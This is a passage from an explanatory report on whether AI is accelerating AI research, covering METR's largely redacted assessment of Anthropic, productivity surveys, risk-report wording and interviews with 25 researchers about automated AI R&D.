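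METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster. This rules out the most obvious explanation other than AI, but companies can also progress faster because they hire good people, collect better data or have a lucky idea. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd similarly argued that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump in capability with the next model, Mythos Preview.

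Anthropic surveyed its researchers about how much AI helps them for its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. In a later survey that Todd describes, one of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. That is about 6 per cent, but even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all the company's researchers who think so could be as high as 27 per cent.

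People can also mean different things by productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for the claim that AI has made staff four times as productive. The company would have to be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

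Even a true fourfold gain in labour wouldn't make research four times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. In the formula for research output from the previous section, with *σ* = 1 and equal weights, quadrupling labour without adding computing power only doubles output, so a fourfold gain in labour and a twofold gain in progress could both be real.

METR's finding is strong evidence that AI already speeds up AI research at one leading company. It is weaker evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's training computation was still growing, though no faster than before. One comparison between two periods also cannot show whether the pace will keep rising. The 2026 estimate was that each index point raised research productivity by about 9 per cent, below the threshold of 15 per cent, but this estimate is too rough for METR's result to settle whether progress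 has passed the threshold.

METR looked for reasons why progress might not speed up further, and found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But it reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

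### Evidence the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions but could not share important intermediate measurements, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to take the claim that there are no serious bottlenecks largely on trust.

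The missing evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it all together. The people who worked on the assessment did not all agree, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of them judged that Anthropic was probably progressing about twice as fast.

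METR also disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

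An earlier statement by Anthropic shows why outside access is useful. Anthropic told the public in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). Brinsa compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

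The wording matters because companies tie safety commitments to such levels. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the review, Cotra concluded in a separate post that Anthropic had probably also crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

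Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's central estimate is right, progress sped up several times as much as he predicted, but if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, he was about right.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about where automated research might lead. They held the interviews in August and September 2025, before most of this acceleration, and published the results in March 2026 as *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

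Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI would first become very good at programming, then take over parts of research under human direction, and eventually run whole research projects. They disagreed about how hard the later stages would be. Most of those at AI companies thought the path was fairly clear and needed only steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

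Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad, which fits models' poor results on judging research proposals. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Sixteen expressed some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

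The researchers interviewed also disagreed about thresholds. One company researcher expected a "bootstrapping level", at which a model can judge its own answers well enough that human time no longer limits progress. Another objected to treating self-improvement as something that doesn't exist today and that somebody will one day switch on, saying, "But to me, it seems much more gradual." The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI look more like the second description so far, since AI's share of the work has grown gradually. They don't rule out a sharp change later, if AI takes over the judgements that still need people.

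Researchers on each side had explanations for the other side's views. People at the companies said they had watched sceptical arguments fail year after year, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that companies have reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. People who believe strongly in rapid progress may also be more likely to join an AI company, so working there may not be what convinced them.

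Twenty of the 25 interviewees regarded the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but that proportion may not hold for AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through professional contacts, including people they knew from an AI safety training programme. Those who accepted may also have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

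Twenty participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release AI that can greatly speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it for themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on circumstances. The ten mostly reasoned that a company wouldn't want to help its competitors, or that its limited computing power would be more useful for its own research. If they are right, public models will fall further behind the ones companies use for research, and outsiders could fail to notice an acceleration in research until well after it begins.
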